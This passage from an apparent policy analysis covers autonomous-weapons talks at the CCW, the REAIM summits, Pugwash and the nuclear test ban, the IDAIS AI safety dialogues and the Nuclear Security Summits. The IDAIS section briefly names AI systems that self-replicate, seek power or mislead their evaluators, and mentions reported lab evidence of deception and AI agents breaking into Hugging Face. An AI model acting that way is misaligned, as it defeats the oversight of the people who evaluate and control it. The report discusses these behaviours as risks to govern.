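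The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group during those three years and kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for a two-part approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. They also show how much remained open in 2024:

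- Russia and Türkiye wanted an agreed definition before any discussion of rules. Most other states thought a working description was enough, but could not agree on one.
- Nearly everyone except Russia and a few others would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. Austria, Mexico and Pakistan also wanted to prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace back to a responsible person, which the United States opposed.
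- New Zealand and Pakistan wanted to ban the targeting of people. Germany, Israel and Britain opposed such a categorical limit and argued that the legality of an attack depends on its context.

The third dispute divided states that are otherwise allies, and it would follow them into any other forum.

Meanwhile the CCW was barely functioning. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the annual meeting in November 2024 was held informally because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the other states restricted the role of observers. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the president, from Uganda, had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

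Support for negotiations grew all the same. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a good enough basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had taken this position by August 2026, 66 of them CCW members. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but it gave the Review Conference a text to work from.

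### Before the Review Conference

In mid-October the seven states led by Brazil and Austria submitted the proposal to negotiate that would fail in November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal called for an expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. The seven did not list any prohibitions and left those to the negotiators.

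Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the discussions on the mandate, circulated a slower version on 23 October. It included 15 days of negotiations in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described China's position on autonomous weapons as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

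The 163 votes overstate the support for any particular treaty. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement. Only the 70 or so mentioned above were ready to negotiate from the existing text.

The United States set out its alternative in a working paper of 4 November, proposing that the expert group spend five more years writing a non-binding document. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek's coverage, summarises the US reasons. The United States argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratify it. It also argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons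 to be indiscriminate by nature, and that autonomy may even reduce the danger to civilians.

The point about speed is somewhat persuasive, since CCW members have talked since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, but it is hard to reconcile with a request for five more years. The point about civilians depends on the weapon and where an army uses it, so it is a stronger objection to a total ban than to restrictions.

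### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US and Russia were likely to resist binding rules. Russia then blocked the agenda, demanding that observers such as the European Union and campaign groups speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the discussions behind closed doors, where they stayed for much of the week.

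*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened there. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his view of the two governments' motives needs some caution, but the changes in the wording are easier to follow. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's timetable, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The mandate then became weaker with almost every draft.

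| Date | What the draft mandate asked of the expert group |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
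| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that France proposed a compromise combining binding and non-binding provisions. A version of this appeared in Friday night's drafts but was later removed. The 2:00 text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept any negotiations.

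It is less clear how much the United States did on the last night, when Russia's veto made its own unnecessary. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were standing behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

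The final mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

### Achievement or missed opportunity

Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" because states now have a mandate to produce an instrument. She said the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. Thöni agreed. He expected the talks to clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

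The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said they had missed an opportunity. It and Guterres had jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, questioned whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

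The earlier mandates partly support Nakamitsu's view. The expert group could work only on "possible measures" after 2021 and on "elements of an instrument" after 2023, and now it is to write the instrument itself. But the mandate still uses the verb "elaborate", which states had already agreed to in 2021, and any member can still block the instrument's content, the recommendation on its legal status and its final adoption. The critics therefore seem closer to the truth. The talks will probably continue until 2028 because they have a new mandate and dates to meet, but states have again put off the most important decision, so the process counts as stalled in the terms used here.

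The procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing protocols. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed by this, at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

### Is the landmine route open?

International law does not prevent willing states from starting treaty talks outside the CCW, as Canada did in 1996. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree, as Le Poidevin reported. According to Amnesty International UK, Amnesty International called for an outside process after the 2021 Review Conference, modelled on those for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold also concluded that an outside process was needed after the latest Review Conference.

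Another route starts inside the convention, where Article 8 allows a majority of members to call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. With 128 members, a majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. That margin is thin, and a government that has joined a statement in Geneva may hesitate to sign a formal request that the United States and Russia oppose. Opponents would probably also argue that the conference would need consensus to adopt the protocol. A separate treaty conference, or one that the General Assembly convenes, could set its own voting rules.

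The main argument for leaving is that a stronger text matters more than universal agreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records Austria's warning to the expert group that a low-quality definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus, but the November result is evidence against that.

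A treaty outside the CCW would probably not include the main producers. The Mine Ban Treaty did not include them either, but it could still help its members a great deal. Most mine victims lived in poorer countries, where mines from old wars remained in the ground, and those countries benefited from clearing their land whatever Russia or China did. A ban on autonomous weapons would offer much less to a member with an enemy outside the treaty, because the member would give up a weapon that its enemy could keep. Finland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty for the same reason.

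Ukraine complicates this picture. It is at war with Russia and depends heavily on drones, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that it was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol. It may have judged that a CCW protocol could not take effect without Russia's consent. Its position on a treaty that did not bind Russia would be a better test.

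A second difficulty is that much of an autonomous weapon is software. A mine is a single-purpose object that soldiers can count and destroy. The ability to select targets may be one setting on a drone that a human pilot can also fly, and similar image-recognition software has civilian uses. An army could remove the function before an inspection and restore it with an update. Supporters of a treaty can answer that states have regulated dual-use technology before. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but still allowed armies to use lasers to measure distance. A similar rule could prohibit attacks on people that no human has approved, without restricting the software itself.

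That answer makes verification harder, because somebody would have to establish what a human did before each strike. Verification is already difficult. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the weapons as "already a reality", but according to Swissinfo, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm at a press conference in Geneva that anyone had ever used one. The wreck of a drone may not show whether its operator approved the attack. Electronic records might, but the army under suspicion would hold them.

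The Mine Ban Treaty has lasted without inspectors, so a treaty can be adopted and survive despite weak verification. But the *Landmine Monitor* can use mines in the ground and the injuries they cause as evidence. A monitor of autonomous weapons would often have to rely on leaks, and would find it much harder to embarrass a government that denied the accusations.

Willing states could probably conclude their own treaty and sustain it with annual meetings and a small secretariat. It would have only a modest effect, at least at first, on the armies most likely to use these weapons. The states would also have to settle their differences over whether machines may ever target people, a question that Russia's veto has so far made less urgent. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have made an offer like Canada's.

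### The REAIM summits and a new UN research centre

Armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and suggest targets to human commanders. The autonomous weapons talks do not cover most of these uses. In 2023, the Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to discuss these uses.

More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action at the first summit in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries adopted a 20-point "Blueprint for Action", according to Palayer and Bruun. China, India and Israel attended but did not join, and the hosts had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to press reports. Neither the United States nor China did.

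REAIM has survived two changes of host but has lost about half of its signatories and both leading AI powers. Even if it fully succeeded, REAIM would not satisfy Stop Killer Robots, whose members went to A Coruña to argue that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The loss of signatories suggests that leaving out legal obligations is not always enough to keep major powers in an initiative.

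In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States and Russia voted against.

Both countries nevertheless reportedly help to fund the Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) established in the summer of 2026. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received funding from all five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), as Boston 25 News reported in October. The centre is writing voluntary guidelines for the defence industry and runs a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

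Funding research commits a government to very little, which is probably why rivals that could not accept the word "negotiate" in November can support the same centre. The funding also gives the centre a permanent staff that works on military AI all year, which neither REAIM nor the CCW talks have. The centre's next test will be whether all five governments renew their funding.

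## Scientists' meetings across rival blocs

Governments that refuse to negotiate with each other sometimes still let their scientists meet. Diplomats call these meetings unofficial or track-two dialogue because the participants do not speak for their governments. For the same reason, the scientists can keep meeting after official talks have stopped. They first work out what they can agree on technically, such as how small an explosion an instrument can detect. They then explain it to officials at home, so that both governments start from the same facts if they ever negotiate.

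The second step is the weakest. Even an excellent idea brought home from a meeting can go unused if no minister listens to the expert, but experts who are too close to their government may only repeat its position abroad.

### Pugwash

The best-known dialogue of this kind began, like the Global Call, with a public appeal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the appeal, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955. It warned that nuclear war could end the human species and asked scientists to hold a conference on how to prevent such a war. It had 11 signatories, compared with the Global Call's 300, and only one of the 11 came from a communist country.

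The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another signatory, and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already worked out an agenda for an East-West meeting. Rotblat recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that India's prime minister offered to host it in New Delhi, and invitations went out for December 1956. Then the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out, Russell cancelled the meeting, and India's support lapsed. The organisers turned to Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio businessman they had not taken seriously at first. Within days of the manifesto's launch, he had written to offer money and a house in his birthplace, the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash.

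In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat thought they would probably quarrel and never meet again. Instead they agreed on most of the agenda, which he attributed to their scientific training and familiarity with one another's work. Self-selection probably helped too, since scientists who thought such talks pointless or disloyal would have stayed at home.

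Before leaving, the participants set up a continuing committee made up of Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn. The committee met in London that December and argued for two days about what to do next. Rabinowitch wanted meetings that would clarify the scientists' own thinking. Leo Szilard, who was not a member, wanted smaller ones aimed at governments and immediate political problems. The committee chose to alternate between the two and to hold large public meetings only rarely. Pugwash held about two conferences a year at first, and later held one conference and up to ten small workshops a year.

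National groups took on much of the remaining work, such as choosing participants and raising money for their travel. The Soviet Academy of Sciences used its influence to send its best people, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences came to host the American group. This arrangement also made Pugwash less dependent on Eaton, whose open friendliness towards Moscow had begun to embarrass the Americans.

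Pugwash has outlived its founders and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. It fits the definition of "consolidated" awkwardly, because it has no written constitution and has never had a government mandate. Without a mandate, it also doesn't depend on any government for renewal.

### From seismic stations to the 1963 test ban

Scientists' strongest claim to have influenced a Cold War treaty concerns nuclear testing. Nikita Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in 1958, and President Eisenhower joined the moratorium five months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. A permanent ban required a way to detect violations. Radioactive debris reveals a test in the atmosphere, but an underground test mainly produces a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake.

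Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a monitoring system. These were official talks, although the Soviet delegation included Igor Tamm and Nikolai Semenov, who also took part in Pugwash. The experts proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought could detect explosions of about five kilotons or more. Inspectors would visit the site of any tremor that remained suspicious.

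The agreement broke down after new data came in. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so a monitor would confuse more earthquakes with bombs. When the experts met again in 1959, they split along national lines over the same evidence, and the Americans stressed what the network could miss. American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviet Union could weaken the signal by a factor of 300 by testing in a huge cavern, a claim that Physics Today calls exaggerated.

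By 1962 the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections a year. The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would be spies, while American officials suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat without inspections. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested reducing the number of visits needed by placing sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, which would record tremors without foreign staff. In December the Soviet government offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

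The timing suggests that the scientists helped to persuade Moscow, although an American expert panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959. The offer was not enough for an agreement, because the two sides still differed on the number of inspections. The United States had originally wanted 10 to 20 and came down to seven, while the Soviet Union would not go above three (Brac, 1984, *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*). Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied this.

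In the summer of 1963 the American and Soviet governments gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. The experts therefore shaped the treaty mostly by failing to agree about underground tests, which both countries continued for nearly three decades.

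### How much credit the scientists deserve

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in a 1992 article that a small community of American scientists and strategists had developed the idea of arms control, won over the Kennedy administration, and passed the idea on to Soviet colleagues, partly through Pugwash. His main case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, so the article supports the claim about 1963 only indirectly.

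In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which covers the test ban at length, Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists with foreign contacts could change Soviet policy because power was so concentrated. Few people could reach the leader, but a leader they convinced could act without a legislature's approval. In the United States, scientists could get a hearing more easily but had more trouble turning it into lasting policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, cite him for the view that groups like Pugwash shared a "crowded stage" with states.

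Sceptics credit the partial test ban to Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, the public was alarmed about fallout, and Khrushchev was falling out with China. The best evidence for this view is Khrushchev's change of mind, which seismology cannot explain. He rejected a British and American draft of the ban in August 1962, before the crisis, but accepted much the same terms a year later.

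Some unofficial go-betweens were not scientists. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, visited Khrushchev for Kennedy in 1962 and again in 1963 to get the talks moving. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) considers his role small but important.

The sceptics are probably right about the date of the treaty. They have more trouble explaining its scope, because both leaders said they wanted a complete ban, and doubts about detecting underground tests did much to prevent one. Pugwash itself played a smaller part, offering a useful idea about banning underground tests, the part of the ban that governments then dropped.

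Scientists kept a nuclear test ban on the agenda. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1985 and 1986, the American physicist Thomas Cochran and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov led an unofficial project to demonstrate that seismic monitoring could verify a low-threshold test ban, according to Columbia University. Spector reported in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* that nine members of Pugwash's executive committee wrote to the two presidents in 1992 to ask for a permanent ban. The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

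### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In 2023, four computer scientists started a similar series of meetings on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They were Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises the meetings, usually with a local partner. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement.

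| Meeting | Main subject | What the statement asked of states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | A shared view of the risks, just before the first AI summit | Coordinate research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Register the most advanced models, and admit to global markets only countries whose rules pass an international audit |
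| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines | Agree on emergency plans, demand evidence of safety from developers, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Require safety tests before and after release, and set verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate them |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | Set legal thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and screen orders for synthetic DNA |

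The Beijing meeting has had the most obvious afterlife. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
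- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The rest depend on the last of these, since tests are of little use if a system can hide what it can do. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers and calls on them and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

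In Venice the participants tried to work out how states could enforce these lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explained that developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the lines, and an international body would help those authorities coordinate. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the meeting. Futurism found the Venice text detailed on remedies but vague about the risks. That is a fair criticism of the text on its own, though the Beijing statement had named the main dangers six months earlier.

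The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, predicts that criminals and other groups with very little capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It mentions loss of control over AI, which was central to the earlier meetings, only briefly near the end, and never uses the term "red lines". Criminal cyberattacks are probably an easier subject for rival governments to accept, because a red line restricts a country's own developers, while Washington and Beijing can both regard a criminal with a powerful hacking tool as an enemy.

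It is hard to establish whether the scientists' wording has reached official texts. The World Economic Forum (2025), which is not a government body, referred to the Beijing statement when it proposed its own behavioural red lines for AI. A closer case is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the authorities released on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reported that the framework names AI systems that improve themselves and systems that deceive their evaluators, both of which are on the Beijing list.

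The overlap does not show that the Chinese officials took these ideas from IDAIS. By then, laboratories had published their own evidence of deception, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The framework is also only guidance, whereas the scientists wanted enforceable limits.

### Pugwash and IDAIS compared

IDAIS has a permanent organiser with its own staff, which Pugwash lacked at the start. It also does some work between meetings, including a joint seminar at Tsinghua in March 2026 described in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But its meetings have become less frequent. The first three took place within eleven months, the next two followed after gaps of about ten and nine months, and no sixth appears to have taken place by early December 2026. IDAIS's website names the hosts of its meetings but not its donors,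 so it is difficult to say how secure its funding is. All four founders were still present at the London meeting, so IDAIS has yet to lose one.

The scientists have had uneven access to leaders. They presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS says the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Organisers have an incentive to report enthusiasm, and officials can express it without committing to anything. IDAIS mentions no equivalent meetings with senior American officials. Pugwash had better access in Washington, at least for a time. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

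Rotblat wrote that the leading Soviet members of Pugwash were not afraid to speak their minds, but he also described a case in which one of them disagreed with his government only in private. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea as propaganda, and it was rejected. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal.

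The Chinese participants in IDAIS include people close to the state, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry. Some of them have signed statements that go further than official policy. The Beijing statement warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", but existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policymaking, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). Going further than a government is easier than contradicting it, so a Chinese signatory would show more independence by publicly criticising a Chinese policy on AI, or by pressing the government to accept the international audits proposed in the statement.

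Western participants have had similar problems. British atomic scientists had their own association in the 1950s, but its well-connected vice presidents blocked statements against nuclear weapons once Britain had decided to build a bomb. Rotblat thought this made the association useless, and it dissolved in 1959.

The largest difference is who builds the technology. Governments owned the bombs, so a physicist who persuaded a government had reached the people who could act. Private companies build most frontier AI, and some of their staff attend IDAIS. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed those from Venice and Shanghai. Company staff know what current models can do and how companies test them, which an academic may not. They also have careers and often shares at stake, and their employers compete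 with one another. Like the company staff who signed the Global Call, they cannot commit their firms to anything.

A government can take over part of this work without joining IDAIS. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) shows that Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, with some of the same scientists and a researcher from Huawei. The exchange was meant to increase investment in safety research, which is less contentious than prohibitions. If IDAIS ran out of money, such exchanges could continue its technical discussions, but probably not its demands on states.

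Scientists can keep a question open and stay in contact for a very long time. Pugwash continued to meet when the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan interrupted official relations, and some of its members spent decades on the test ban. But they could not choose between three inspections a year and seven, because that depended on how much spying one government would tolerate and how much cheating the other would risk. Governments will also have to decide how dangerous an AI model must be before its release is delayed, and who may test it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*), so scientists can now take such questions to an official channel.

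## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Between 2010 and 2016 the leaders of more than 50 countries held four Nuclear Security Summits, which aimed to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. They are the closest precedent for the AI summits that began in 2023. A single leader started the nuclear summits, countries took part by invitation, and the series had no treaty or permanent secretariat.

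A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Producing either takes a large and expensive plant, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal the material. Research reactors in dozens of countries ran on HEU, and their operators did not always guard it well. No international inspectors checked their security, because governments treated protecting nuclear material as a purely national matter. In April 2009 President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama’s last Nuclear Security Summit*.

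### How the summits worked

In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Laura Holgate recalls being given the job of designing the first summit when she joined Obama's National Security Council in August 2009. Her team chose about 50 countries, which held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. She thought experts already knew how to protect the material but governments lacked the will to make expensive decisions. The team therefore wanted national leaders to attend, and counted on Obama's "star power" to attract those who worried little about nuclear terrorism. It kept the summit outside the UN to avoid the usual procedural fights.

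Each leader appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who could speak for the leader and get ministries at home to act. The sherpas spent much of their time on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. Their deputies, the "sous-sherpas", worked on the substance and negotiated the communiqué. Because every participant had to accept it, the communiqué was general and full of caveats.

The more specific promises did not need consensus. For the first summit, the Americans asked each leader to bring a "house gift", an action that the country would take or had recently completed. US embassies lobbied for these pledges and offered technical help. At the second summit, groups of countries began to make joint pledges, or "gift baskets". Any participant could propose one, and the only real requirement was that other countries join. A government that disliked a proposal could stay out but, unlike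 in the autonomous weapons talks, could not stop the others from going ahead.

Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, counted the pledges made at the first three meetings.

| Summit | Main results |
| --- | --- |
| Washington, April 2010 | 60 national pledges and a detailed work plan |
| Seoul, 2012 | About 100 new national pledges and the first 13 gift baskets |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 14 gift baskets, more than half of them updates of earlier ones |
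| Washington, March–April 2016 | Action plans for five existing bodies, and a contact group of senior officials |

The most ambitious gift basket came from The Hague, where 35 countries promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines in their own rules and to accept reviews by foreign experts. China and India joined it in 2016. By then, its sponsors had introduced it at the IAEA as an "information circular", a document that any state could support, including states not invited to the summits.

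Nobody had the power to check whether a country kept its pledges. Before the Seoul summit, the organisers proposed a standard form for progress reports, but governments rejected it. More than 90 per cent of them still submitted their own reports in 2012 and 2014. The next summit served as a deadline, since few leaders wanted to arrive with no progress to report.

### What the summits achieved

By the Seoul summit, governments had kept more than 90 per cent of the pledges they made in 2010, according to Cann and colleagues. The share is impressive, but it covers only the first 60 pledges, some of which were for work that countries had already finished, and it relies heavily on governments' own reports. There appears to be no comparable figure for the later summits, which produced most of the more than 935 total commitments counted in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport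 and Connolly, 2018).

The removal of nuclear material is easier to confirm. Countries removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and separated plutonium during the summit years. Estimates of how many countries gave up their stocks vary:

- Cann and colleagues counted 12 countries that had newly become free of HEU by early 2016.
- Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted at least eight summit participants that had eliminated their weapons-usable material.
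- Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, gives 15 countries that eliminated their civilian stocks.

The counts probably differ because they were taken at different dates and include different materials. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015, and to 22 by 2018. Kutchesfahani and colleagues compare the 22 with an earlier total of more than 50. This overstates the summits' effect because much of that decline came before 2010.

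Governments had planned some of these removals for years, and the summits sped them up. The timing mattered in Ukraine, which had promised in 2010 to give up all its HEU by 2012. It finished about a year before the conflict over Crimea began, so the bomb material was gone before the country was at war.

The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in transit between countries. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material in use or storage within their own countries, but ratification was slow. Only 18 of the summit countries had ratified the amendment before the first summit, and another 26 acted on pledges to do so by January 2016. The number of ratifications passed the required threshold just before the last summit, and the amendment took effect in May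 2016.

Of the 116 states that had accepted the amendment by mid-2018, only 47 had participated in the summits. Attention from the summits may have encouraged some of the others to ratify, but the IAEA and many national officials had also promoted the amendment for years, so the summits were only part of the reason for its spread.

The summits did little to change the underlying system for securing nuclear material. There are still no international inspections of how well countries protect their material, and participants never settled whether the summits should cover material in weapons programmes.

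### The last summit and the action plans

Russia attended the first three summits but was the only one of the 53 invited countries to decline the fourth. By then its relations with the West had broken down over Ukraine. In an essay published alongside Kutchesfahani and colleagues' review, Holgate described Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

Russia's absence did not end the series. Before the 2016 summit took place, Cann and colleagues were already describing it as the last. Holgate attributes the decision to end the series to "Summit fatigue" among the leaders. Their communiqué announced "the end of the Nuclear Security Summit process in this format". Obama left office the following January.

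The leaders approved action plans for five existing bodies. Three of them, the UN, the IAEA and the police organisation Interpol, have permanent staff. The other two are looser partnerships: the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, in which more than 80 countries share their experience, and the Global Partnership, which the G8 countries began and which funds work against weapons of mass destruction. The plans were voluntary and undemanding. One item in the IAEA plan, according to The American Presidency Project, was to "advocate for the IAEA to continue its leading role" in coordination, which a diplomat could do in a speech. *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* (2020) calls the plans modest, finds that they largely endorsed work already under way, and reports mixed results.

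The plans also had to win over countries that the summits had left out. For *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit*, Matchett (2018) interviewed some of the American organisers, who had first aimed for 25 countries and then doubled the list to avoid complaints. Gary Samore, one of the organisers, wanted to focus "on the countries that really count". Holgate estimated that fully open invitations would have added only about ten more countries.

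The resentment was strongest in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. Several excluded states blocked any mention of the summits in IAEA statements. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, said in 2016 that delegates could not mention them: "It sounds comical, but you cannot." Of the three main gift baskets that summit countries had brought to the IAEA by 2018, only one had support from any excluded state. Matchett concludes that keeping these countries out may have done more harm than good, since the gift baskets already let willing countries go ahead without the rest.

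Holgate partly disagrees. She wrote that when IAEA ministers met in December 2016, the arguments about money, military material and disarmament came from essentially the same countries that had been most active at the summits. Matchett's explanation better fits the poor response to the gift baskets, but Holgate's observation is more worrying for summits in general because it suggests that an agreement between leaders had little influence on their own diplomats eight months later.

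### What remained

The Nuclear Security Contact Group was meant to meet once a year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to keep the sherpas in touch and follow up on old pledges. In October 2016, 40 governments, including China and India but not Russia, endorsed its principles (IAEA, *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada*, 2016). Canada led the group first, then Jordan. But it struggled to keep senior officials interested and became dormant during the pandemic, according to Neakrase.

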